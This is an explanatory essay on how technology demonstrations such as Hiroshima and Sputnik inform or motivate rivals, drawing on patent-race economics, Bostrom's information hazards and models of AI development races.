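# What technology demonstrations teach rivals and what they provoke them to do

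## What a rival can learn from a demonstration, and what it can be moved to do

A technology demonstration is an event that shows a technology working, such as a weapons test, a satellite launch or the release of a product that the public can try. Announcements and plans don't count, because they show only what somebody hopes to do. The event need not be public, so a secret explosion is a demonstration to any foreign state that detects it. A rival is any state or firm that competes with the demonstrator and could pursue the same technology. Rivals that take up a technology after seeing it work may have learned something that made the job easier. They may also have gained the will, money and urgency to do something they could already do.

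On 6 August 1945, ten German nuclear physicists heard that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. The Allies were holding them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recording their conversations. Werner Heisenberg, who had directed the German uranium project, at first dismissed the whole story, according to the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* in the online archive German History in Documents and Images (GHDI). After the nine o'clock news confirmed it, the physicists began working out how the Americans had made the bomb. Paul Harteck proposed either a photochemical process or enormous numbers of mass spectrographs, instruments that sort atoms by weight. Karl Wirtz preferred photochemistry or diffusion.

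Twelve years later, Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader of the US Senate, was entertaining friends in Texas when he heard that the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. He later wrote that the sky that night "seemed almost alien". *One Small Ball in the Air*, a history of those weeks, adds that Johnson also saw an issue that could help his career and his party and, citing an aide, that he began planning a Senate inquiry that same night. The satellite's passage overhead had not taught him how to build a rocket, but it prompted hearings that, according to NASA's *60 years ago*, ran for six weeks and took more than 1,300 pages of testimony from 73 expert witnesses.

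The physicists' evening is an example of an *informational effect*, a change in what a rival believes or knows how to do because of a demonstration. Johnson's is an example of a *motivational effect*, a change in the priority, money, urgency or political permission that a rival gives to a technology. The distinction matters because people worry about two different outcomes. *Proliferation* is an increase in the number of actors who have a capability. *Racing* is when actors speed up, and spend more or take more risk, because of what their rivals do. Many states can acquire a weapon without racing, and a race between two states need not spread the weapon to others.

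Recent work on AI also separates what a rival learns from what it is moved to do. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how smaller wars might change the dangers of AI, treats arms racing and proliferation as separate pathways, both driven by the spread of a capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that trails the leader in AI and advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. If that fraction were 5 per cent (an invented figure), a follower ten units behind would gain half a unit a month from diffusion, and less as it drew closer. A demonstration could affect diffusion by leaking something useful, or research by persuading the follower to do more of its own.

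### What there is to learn

*Feasibility information*, also called an existence proof, is the news that something can be done. Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, learned that an atomic bomb was possible from a news bulletin about Hiroshima. He told the other German scientists interned with him at Farm Hall that he had not thought it would be possible for another twenty years.

*Method information* is knowledge of how the demonstrator did it. Rivals get it from published papers, spies, former staff, debris or the product itself, as when a carmaker buys a competitor's engine and takes it apart. It overlaps with information about feasibility, because even a brief news report tends to reveal something about the method. Heisenberg remarked that 180,000 people had worked on the American bomb, and Harteck replied that this was a hundred times more than Germany had. The figure revealed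 little about the physics, but it made it less likely that the Americans had found an easy shortcut.

*Demand information* is evidence of how much users, buyers or voters want what was demonstrated. If a phone maker's folding handset sells out in a week, a competitor learns that customers will pay for one, even if its own engineers could have built the hinge years ago. For weapons, the buyers are armed forces, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that a capability proven in a small war creates demand signals for rivals who only watched.

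A rival can also learn about the demonstrator's *position and intentions*, meaning how far along it is and what it seems to be after. Americans, for example, read Sputnik as a sign of Soviet superiority in missiles. This information is often out of date. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible to rivals only after a deployment lag, so rivals have to guess a firm's current position. In the model, a longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before anyone responds, and the firm stands to gain more by breaking an agreement to go slowly.

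### What there is to be moved to do

*Priority* is the rank a technology holds among the things a rival could work on. NASA recounts that President Eisenhower set up a scientific committee less than seven weeks after Sputnik to advise on a response, and that by February 1958 it had recommended a new civilian space agency. Priority can rise without any new spending, for instance when a ministry moves its best engineers from radar to rockets. A rival can also commit more *money*, as when a parliament doubles a research budget. The extreme form of both is a crash programme, a project that gets first call on money, people and materials in order to finish sooner.

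*Urgency* is how soon a rival wants the result and what it will give up to get it earlier. A firm that drops a round of safety tests to ship by spring has become more urgent, whatever its budget. Some experimental evidence suggests that bad news about one's position is enough to increase urgency. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people into a simplified race in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Unsafe development attracted participants when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage, while their general taste for risk predicted little. The finding about position comes from exploratory analyses and needs to be replicated, and the participants were individuals, not governments.

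*Political permission* is what leaders can ask for without being refused or ridiculed. Sputnik gave supporters of federal aid to education a new argument. The US Senate had resisted such aid for decades, according to its *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*. On the day Sputnik first orbited, a committee clerk, Stewart McClure, sent the chairman a memo. McClure's idea, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, was to improve an education bill's chances by promoting it as a defence measure, and the bill's two authors put "National Defense" in its name.

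A rival need not copy what it has seen. In the MIT course *Emerging Technology + International Security*, Lin-Greenberg says that a state that meets a military innovation can adopt it, counter it, look for allies or stay neutral. A government that responds to a new bomber by building air defences has been moved to act, but it would not appear in a count of countries with bombers. Counting copies therefore tends to understate how much a demonstration motivates rivals.

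### Wiener's fifty per cent

In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter from the early 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener makes a much stronger claim for the value of knowing that something is feasible. He argues that the most important thing a codebreaker can know is that the message is not gibberish, which is why the other side sometimes mixes in meaningless strings of characters. He treats nature as a code too, and says that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

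Wiener concluded from this that the only secret the United States might have kept about the atomic bomb was that one was possible, and that it revealed this secret to everybody by using one. He thought able scientists and good laboratories were so widespread that others would repeat the work, more or less independently, in a few years.

Wiener does not spell out the mechanism, but it is easy to reconstruct. When an experiment fails, the researchers may have picked a bad method, or no good method may exist. People give up because of the second possibility. A demonstration rules it out, so the sensible response to failure is to try another method. It also justifies paying for several approaches at once, since at least one approach must work.

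Wiener's fifty per cent is a figure of speech, and he offers no measurement to support it. It describes progress in thinking and leaves out the factories. Harteck said at Farm Hall that the German group had known a bomb could be made if they could get enough material; they did not have the staff or the means to get it. The same night, Heisenberg said he thought Soviet physicists could make a bomb too, because there was "not much to it if you know the fission". Hahn disagreed, answering that the Americans and British were vastly superior at separating isotopes, the hard industrial step.

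The political scientist Michael Horowitz's theory of military diffusion, which Lin-Greenberg teaches, supports Hahn's view. According to the theory, an innovation spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more an organisation must change to use it. Carrier warfare, for example, requires a lot of money and organisational change, and it spread slowly even though nobody doubted that aircraft carriers were possible. But the theory covers only what rivals are able to do, and Lin-Greenberg notes in slides on the theory that it ignores why states innovate.

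Wiener also roughly estimates how long secrecy among colleagues delayed their work. During the Second World War the same integral equation came up in three military projects, each closed off from the others, and solving it in all three took the equivalent of three separate discoveries. Wiener put the delay at six months to a year, "and probably considerably more". The later teams seem to have lacked both the method and the news that anyone had found one, so the delay can't be attributed to lacking the method alone.

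### Bostrom's information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of the forms are directly relevant to demonstrations.

A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Such data is the most complete form of method information.

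An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He also includes the "mere demonstration" that something is possible, which can make it more likely that someone will try to replicate it and succeed. The category therefore covers both a rough method, such as using fission, and the knowledge that something works. The two are worth distinguishing because a person could have either without the other.

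An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and whoever singles out the promising ones shortens the search. Clumsy secrecy can have the same result, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the thing is worth having. Attention hazards are hard to classify as either teaching a rival or provoking it, because the adversary learns where to look, though no new science, and probably changes its priorities as a result.

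Two of Bostrom's other forms also apply here. *Signalling hazards* concern what an act reveals about the sender, which corresponds to news of position and intentions. *Evocation hazards* come from the manner of presentation, because a vivid account can stir up states of mind that a dry account of the same event would not. A satellite crossing the evening sky is an extremely vivid presentation.

Bostrom also saw that information and racing could reinforce each other. If secrets leak faster when the gap between leader and follower is wide, a leader who races ahead may gain little lasting advantage and mostly bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. The diffusion term in *Agreements Have a Clock* behaves this way, with the follower gaining most when it is furthest behind.

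### When the news creates the will

The division has a serious weakness, because news that something is possible can itself lead somebody to fund it, so that one event both teaches a rival and moves it to act. Wiener's argument does not separate the two effects. He says that when a scientist knows an answer exists, "his entire attitude" changes, which sounds as much like resolve as like knowledge.

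The German nuclear project shows how closely a government's funding can be tied to what it believes is possible. Heisenberg recalled that large funds first arrived in the spring of 1942, after the physicists had convinced Bernhard Rust, the education minister, that they had definite proof it could be done. ("It" may have meant a reactor; later the same night, Heisenberg said he had been sure of a "uranium engine" and never expected a bomb.) Support also depended on whether the work could be finished in time for the war. By GHDI's account, the project ended in June 1942 after the researchers told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources at hand.

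Permission similarly depended on belief. Heisenberg said that the group would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend that the government put 120,000 men on the work. Knowing that an enemy bomb worked would presumably have given them some of that courage. But these were defeated men explaining a failure to one another, and they disagreed about its cause. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, and Hahn did not believe him. Their testimony illustrates the link between proof and money but does not establish how strong it was.

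*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this link formally. A leading state and a lagging one can each race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or accept a pause. They race when both are confident that superintelligence is possible and neither considers catastrophe bad enough to deter it. Moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither state is sure that there is a race to win. A demonstration that removed this doubt would make a pause harder to sustain, even if it taught neither state how to build anything.

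A rival's alarm can also increase its knowledge, because a government that has decided to spend will hire specialists, send spies and read papers it used to ignore. In theory, the two effects can still be separated by changing what the rival believes while holding its stakes fixed, then changing its stakes while holding its beliefs fixed. In real cases, the clearest evidence comes from rivals that already believed the technology was feasible. The United States was already building its own satellite when Sputnik was launched, so news that a satellite was feasible can explain little of its reaction.

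### Terms for artificial intelligence

The AI cases rely on three technical terms. A *language model* is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce text, including answers, essays and computer code. It learns through *training*, in which a procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or weights, so that its output fits the examples better. *Compute* is the processing power this takes. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so compute is often the scarcest thing a rival needs.

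A developer can show such a model in several ways, which reveal very different amounts. A public chat service proves that the model works and shows how many people want it. A research paper may explain the method. A release with *open weights* lets anyone download the model's parameters and run them, so a rival with enough hardware gets the capability at once. Developers who release weights usually keep back the training code and data, however, so the rival still has to work out how to train the next model.

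## A decision model that separates the two effects

A rival deciding whether to pursue a technology weighs the project's chance of success (p), the value of success (V) and the cost of the attempt (c). In the simplest model, the rival invests when the project's expected value is greater than its cost, or p × V > c. If it thinks a project worth 50 has a one in five chance of success, it will invest as long as the attempt costs less than 10.

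A demonstration can change p, c or V. News that a technology works raises p. Knowledge of how it works mostly lowers c, because the rival can skip experiments that would have failed. Fear of being left behind raises V. In the four invented cases below, the project costs 10 before the demonstration.

| What the demonstration changes | p × V before | p × V after | Cost after | What the rival does |
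|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility news raises p from 0.1 to 0.95 (V = 60) | 6 | 57 | 10 | Invests |
| Alarm raises V from 8 to 40 (p = 0.95) | 7.6 | 38 | 10 | Invests |
| Method information cuts c from 10 to 6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6 | Invests |
| A leader's success cuts the follower's V from 60 to 9 (p = 0.95) | 57 | 8.55 | 10 | Gives up |

News that a technology is feasible persuades a rival to pursue it if the rival wanted it but thought it was probably impossible. Alarm persuades a rival that knew it could succeed but saw little point in trying. Information about the method persuades a rival that was already close to trying. A follower gives up when coming second becomes worth much less to it, perhaps because the leader now holds a patent, even though it is as sure as ever that the technology can be built.

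Whichever effect leads the rival to invest, an outsider sees a programme that starts soon after a demonstration, so the start date alone can't show which effect was at work.

V is the hardest of the three to classify, because it is partly a belief. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of the case for racing to build superintelligence, points out that the case assumes states know how decisive the military advantage could be. A state that didn't know would have no motive to race. In *Fighting for Lemons*, a model of multi-stage contests, losing a stage is partly good news, because it suggests the opponent thinks the prize is valuable. A rise in V is therefore informational when the rival learns something about the prize, such as how many people would buy it. It is motivational when the people in charge start to care more about the same prize, for example because voters are frightened.

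### Why the credit cannot always be divided

Because the model multiplies p by V, each effect depends on the other. For a rival with p = 0.1, V = 20 and c = 10, the project's expected value is 2, far below c. A demonstration that raises only p, to 0.4, increases the expected value to 8, and one that raises only V, to 60, increases it to 6. The rival doesn't invest in either case. A demonstration that does both increases the expected value to 24, and the rival invests.

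It makes little sense to ask what share of that decision came from knowledge and what share from motive, since neither was enough without the other. The rise in expected value is hard to divide for the same reason, and the split depends on which change is counted first. If the change in belief is counted first, it accounts for 6 of the total rise of 22, and the change in value accounts for the other 16. If the change in value is counted first, it accounts for 4 and the change in belief for 18. Averaging the two orders would give a single split, but it would be a bookkeeping convention, and we would learn nothing about the rival from it.

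The multiplication also explains why some rivals ignore events that others react to strongly. At p = 0.01, even a V of 900 gives an expected value of only 9, so a government that thinks a weapon almost certainly won't work won't pay for one, however frightened it is.

In this model, one rival makes one yes-or-no decision. Real rivals also choose how hard to work, and they watch each other as they go. Economists have modeled such races since the late 1970s, mostly with patents in mind.

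### How a leader's success discourages followers

The *discouragement effect* is the drop in a follower's effort when it learns that a competitor is ahead. It takes an extreme form in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by the economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues. Firms in the model gain experience by spending time on research, and they can't speed this up by working harder. If both firms would lose money by staying in until one of them made the discovery, any head start, however small, drives the follower out. The follower can work out that only one firm can profitably stay and that the more experienced one will outlast it, so it leaves at once. The result fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader.

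*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which luck plays a part and the follower responds less drastically. The follower makes less effort than the leader, and both try harder as the gap closes. If that is right, a demonstration should slow a race if it reveals a wide gap and speed it up if it reveals a narrow one.

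Experiments only partly bear this out. A laboratory test of the 1987 model, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, gave it limited support. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and races did not turn into monopolies as the gap widened. But *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that average effort was highest among tied players, as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, falling behind drew participants to unsafe development, though they also responded to their opponent's previous behaviour. A follower with a risky shortcut may well take it before considering quitting.

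A more serious limitation for studying demonstrations is that firms in the classic models know from the start that the project can succeed, so a competitor's progress can only be bad news.

### How the same success encourages them

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, dropped that assumption. A project's hazard rate is its chance of succeeding in the next short period, given that it hasn't succeeded yet. The firms in Choi's model don't know this rate. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, the other's chance of winning falls because it is now behind. But the success also suggests that the project is easier than the follower feared. Choi sums up the follower's reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?" Whether the follower presses on or becomes discouraged depends on which effect is larger.

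Choi assumed that a firm that leaves the race can never come back, which rules out a rival returning to an abandoned project after seeing a demonstration. *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) lets firms stop and restart freely. Two firms compete for a patent, and winning it requires completing a research stage and then a development stage. The project may be impossible, and each failed attempt makes both firms more doubtful.

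Suppose the firms begin 90 per cent confident that a project is feasible, and each attempt at a feasible project has a one in ten chance of success. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, fifty failures in a row would cut their confidence to about 4 per cent. If the chance of success were only one in a hundred, the same fifty failures would leave their confidence at about 84 per cent, because failures would be common even if the project were feasible. A single success by either firm raises both firms' confidence to 100 per cent. News that a project is feasible therefore matters most after a long run of failures on something that should have worked quickly.

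The firm left behind then has to decide whether the prize is still worth chasing. If k is the cost of an attempt and q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, it stays in only when the prize is worth more than

2k / (q(2 − q)) + 2k / (q(1 − q)).

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the two terms are about 10.5 and 22.2, so the threshold is about 32.7. Two firms that had both reached the development stage would compete for a prize of 30, but a firm still in the research stage would leave.

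The same threshold affects whether a leader wants its rivals to know about a breakthrough. The leader has a strong incentive to publicise it if the prize is below the threshold, because the news drives the other firm out, but would rather keep quiet if the prize is above it. Dosis and Muthoo suggest this but leave a full model of disclosure to future work. If they are right, the real demonstrations that become public are not a random sample of successes, because some leaders will have chosen to reveal them in the hope of a particular reaction.

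A large prize can also slow the early research, because each firm is tempted to let the other pay to find out whether the project is feasible. A valuable technology might then go largely untried until somebody demonstrates it, after which several rivals could move at once.

Dosis and Muthoo cite superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, as a real example. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller announced a ceramic that did this at 35 kelvin, a higher temperature than had seemed possible. After another group presented materials that worked at around 90 kelvin, hundreds of scientists began competing for fame and patents. Dosis and Muthoo offer this as a casual observation, and it doesn't separate the effect of new knowledge from the effect of new ambition.

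Cold fusion is a cleaner case, because the reported success did not hold up. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* recounts how Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Utah announced in 1989 that they had apparently produced fusion energy at room temperature. They had run a single experiment and had not verified it, because they were trying to beat an Italian team that was rumoured to be close. Many attempts to repeat the result followed. Most failed, and research tapered off, though a few scientists carried on. The value of cheap energy presumably did not change in the meantime, so the change was mainly in p, which jumped and then fell back.

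How rivals react to a demonstration depends on how much they still doubt that the goal is attainable. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, separates the encouragement effect of learning that progress is possible from the competition effect of learning that someone else is ahead. Its example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's algorithm by 10 per cent, with a first progress prize set at 1 per cent. If contestants are sure that the goal is attainable, news that somebody has won the progress prize can only discourage them. If they have begun to suspect that it is unattainable, the same news can keep them working. By this logic, the first demonstration of a technology should encourage rivals more than the fifth, because by then they already know the technology works and mainly learn how far behind they are.

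### When information makes a race more dangerous

Rivals that stay in a race must also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Teams also feel some degree of enmity. At maximum enmity, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given the others' choices.

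In one case, two teams have the highest enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, the chance of disaster is zero, because cutting corners on safety would help a team no more than the extra danger would hurt it. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance is one in three, because a team that knows it is weak will cut corners. If both capabilities are public, the chance is about 42 per cent. The leader then sets its safety level by the size of its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

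Even in this model, more openness can lower the risk. With enmity and maximum capability both set at 0.5, the risk falls from 78 per cent when capabilities are private to 67 per cent when they are public.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case of complete ignorance, which is the safest in their model. Research groups knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. They would learn a good deal about both from a working system, which could move them out of that safest case. But the model gives teams no option to stay out of the race, so its results concern how dangerous a race is and can't show whether a demonstration would start one.

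The model also assumes that the best performer always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for two states building a dangerous military technology. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state that is ahead by d in performance (capability minus safety, as before) wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−md)). A lead of 0.2 gives it a 55 per cent chance when m is 1 and a 98 per cent chance when m is 20.

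Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high. Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners on safety. Public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high, and in the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at m = 6. They associate high decisiveness with confidence about what remains to be done, and a demonstration can create that confidence while also revealing who is ahead.

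Their example of successful concealment is South Africa, which assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979, stored it without a public test and had built five more by 1990. They argue that rivals did not respond because they did not know how far behind they were. Perhaps few of those rivals could have built a bomb anyway.

Hostility also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model of the same kind of race, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the model implies that a wider gap between the states lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high.

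Models published in 2026 are more favorable to transparency. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology that could cause a disaster. When the risk is high enough, the firms would like to stop together, but neither wants to stop first. If each firm can observe the other precisely enough, both eventually stop in every equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither firm gains by changing alone). If the observations are very noisy, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result because they modeled a different kind of information. Their teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond.

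*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, assumes that development costs nothing, so no firm drops out because of the expense. Suppose that profits would grow by 6 per cent a year if both firms raced, and that safety research advances at half of racing speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research would then give up 3 percentage points of growth a year, and two equally advanced firms would do better to slow down together if racing carried an effective disaster risk above 3 per cent a year. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. A demonstration could conceivably change the outcome by changing those expectations, even if it had no effect on p, V or c.

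Recent models of AI races deal less well with doubt about feasibility. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* represents that doubt with a parameter σ in the front-runner's chance of winning, 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the front-runner's lead. With a lead of 1, the chance is 98 per cent when σ is 0.25 and 62 per cent when σ is 2. Greater doubt about whether superintelligence is possible should push everybody's chance of building it towards zero, but in this formula it never lowers the front-runner's chance below a half. The finding that doubt favours a pause may therefore depend as much on uncertainty about who would win as on uncertainty about whether anyone could build superintelligence.

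*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, the danger that each lab imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. It holds each lab's research share constant over time, so a demonstration cannot change a lab's effort partway through. Choi's 1991 model remains the more useful one for understanding how a rival's success changes a follower's beliefs.

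### Four tests for real cases

Nobody can observe a government's p or V directly. Dated budgets, memos and designs can still show which of them probably moved.

The first question is how likely the rival thought success was before the demonstration. If it already thought success was likely, news of feasibility could add little to its expected value. Since p can't go above 1, a rival that begins at 0.9 can gain at most 11 per cent, while one that begins at 0.1 can gain tenfold. Documents written before the event are the best evidence of what the rival believed. Memoirs are less reliable, because people who know how a story ended tend to remember having expected it.

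The next step is to check whether the rival's technical approach changed. If its engineers dropped their own design for the demonstrator's, they probably learned a method. If they kept their design and only got more money, alarm is the more likely explanation. This test can mislead, because a bigger budget may let a rival switch to an approach it already knew about but could not afford.

A change in budget or priority shows that the rival's decision changed but not why, since a higher p and a higher V both justify spending more. How the money was spent is better evidence of the cause. If it went to something the demonstration could not have taught anyone about, as with the American education bill after Sputnik, the cause was probably motivational. Cuts are also evidence of an effect, but a discouraged rival may quietly close its programme and so be missing from a list of the countries or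 firms that joined the race.

Finally, was the change already under way? Suppose a ministry's research budget grew by 20 per cent a year for three years before a rival's test and by 25 per cent in the year after it. If the earlier trend would have continued, the test explains at most 5 of those 25 points. Two rival laboratories drawing on the same published science may also reach the same result within months of each other, and the second will look as if it was responding to the first even if it knew nothing about the first laboratory's work.

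## Hiroshima: feasibility, espionage and Stalin's crash programme

The German physicists held at Farm Hall had no programme left to fund, so their reaction to Hiroshima comes close to showing what physicists could learn from the news alone. The clearest change was in Werner Heisenberg's estimate of the *critical mass*, the smallest amount of nuclear explosive that can sustain a chain reaction. The explosive was nearly pure uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest.

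### Heisenberg's two calculations

Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* reprints the conversations with a commentary on the physics. Before the nine o'clock news on 6 August 1945, Heisenberg doubted that the Allies could have ten tons of pure uranium-235. Otto Hahn asked whether 30 kilograms would be enough, and pointed out that Heisenberg used to say 50 kilograms and now said two tons. Heisenberg replied that he preferred not to commit himself, and that they did not know whether the answer was 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms.

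Later that night Heisenberg tried the calculation for Hahn. A powerful explosion requires about 10²⁴ fissions. If every fission releases two neutrons and each splits another nucleus, the number of fissions doubles at each step and reaches 10²⁴ after about 80 steps. Heisenberg assumed that a neutron travels 6 centimetres between collisions. A particle that takes 80 such steps in random directions typically ends up √80 × 6, or about 54, centimetres from its start. He concluded that the uranium had to be a ball of that radius, weighing about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy calculate that such a ball would have weighed 13 tons, three more than any bomber of the war could carry.

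Even with the right weight, the method was wrong, because it assumed that the uranium had to hold every neutron through all 80 steps. The reaction can grow while many neutrons escape, provided that on average more than one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus. On 14 August Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a lecture that took this into account. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) gives his new critical radius as 6.2 centimetres. A uranium ball of that size weighs about 19 kilograms, less than a six-hundredth of the weight of the first one.

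The broadcasts explain only part of the correction. They gave the force of the explosion and the size of the workforce, and a bomb dropped from an aircraft could not weigh 13 tons, but they did not describe how neutrons behave in uranium. They also removed Heisenberg's reason for neglecting the problem. He told Hahn that he had never worked out the critical mass because he had never believed that anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. This fits the mechanism behind Wiener's fifty per cent, in which proof that an answer exists makes it worth looking for.

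The Germans had earlier had a better answer. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) describes an anonymous report to German Army Ordnance in spring 1942 that put the critical mass between 10 and 100 kilograms, a figure usually credited to Heisenberg. In February 1942 he had told senior officials that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of unimaginable force. The text of his talk, in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, correctly describes the need to assemble enough material that few neutrons escape through the surface compared with the number produced inside. It adds that a reactor would produce element 94, now called plutonium, which would probably be just as explosive and much easier to separate.

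Why, then, did he get it so wrong on the first night? Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, thought the explanation was simple. Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, took the mistake as a sign that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb during the war. As *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes him, Heisenberg "could have derived the information if he had tried". Meyer and Schwarz think that the 54-centimetre sum was a simplified picture for Hahn, a chemist. They point to the reactor theory in a report that Heisenberg wrote for the army in 1939 and 1940. It considers a neutron source inside a uranium sphere of radius R, with a neutron-reflecting shell around it. The number of neutrons that escape, divided by the number the source emits, is

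1 / cos(R/l),

where l is a length that depends on the material. The ratio becomes infinite when R reaches πl/2, and that is the critical radius.

The simplified-picture theory is hard to reconcile with Heisenberg's remark that he had never done the calculation. The dispute continues, and McCauley (2024) argues in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer* that its participants have not properly understood the army report. On either account, Heisenberg had the physics he needed years earlier and produced the answer within eight days of learning that a bomb existed.

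His recollections are a poor guide to what he had expected. On 6 August he said that somebody from the Foreign Office had asked him about a year earlier whether an American uranium bomb was possible, and that he had answered no with complete conviction. The next day, according to GHDI's transcript, he recalled telling an SS official in July 1944 that it was absolutely possible.

### What Moscow knew before Hiroshima

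On the night of the bombing, Karl Wirtz and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker guessed that the Russians would need at least ten years to discover the secret. It took them four years, partly because they already knew much of it.

Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He inferred that the research had become secret and in April wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. By then Soviet intelligence had stronger evidence, the report of Britain's Maud Committee, a group of scientists who had concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible.

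The Soviet government restarted work that autumn. The State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352* (1942), dated 28 September, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on fission and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. It also ordered a special laboratory, small quantities of separated uranium-235 for experiments, and a single laboratory centrifuge, to be built by a factory in Kazan. In February 1943 the laboratory became Laboratory No. 2, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, and the government moved it to Moscow.

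Kurchatov read the stolen British papers soon afterwards. In March 1943 he told the government that a bomb could be built much sooner than Soviet scientists who had not seen the papers believed. Espionage had therefore given the few people allowed to read the papers evidence that a bomb was feasible more than two years before Hiroshima.

Espionage soon supplied the method too. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined Los Alamos in 1944 as part of the British delegation. In June 1945 he gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which nobody had yet tested. The bomb used *implosion*, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, separately told Soviet intelligence about implosion.

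The Soviet project was still tiny, given how much its leaders knew. Laboratory No. 2 had only about a hundred staff at the end of 1944, and the country was desperately short of uranium. But the project began to expand before Hiroshima. On 15 May 1945 the State Defense Committee approved more uranium mining and processing for 1945 and 1946. It also set a deadline of 1 January 1946 to finish an institute that would extract uranium and make parts for an experimental reactor. On the same day, according to The Moscow Times (2019), Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the security services, ordered the transfer of special equipment from Germany to a Soviet laboratory.

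### The decree of 20 August 1945

Two weeks after Hiroshima, an edict of the State Defense Committee (1945), signed by Stalin, created a Special Committee under Beria to supervise all work on atomic energy and the First Main Directorate to run the institutes and factories. Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were the only prominent physicists among the committee's nine members. The others were mostly senior party figures and industrial managers. Boris Vannikov gave up his post as commissar of munitions to head the directorate.

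| | September 1942 | August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel is possible | Develop and produce an atomic bomb |
| In charge | Academy of Sciences | Special Committee under Beria |
| Resources | A new laboratory and some experimental equipment | A separate bank account, a department in the state planning agency, and the transfer of whatever institutes and factories the work needs |
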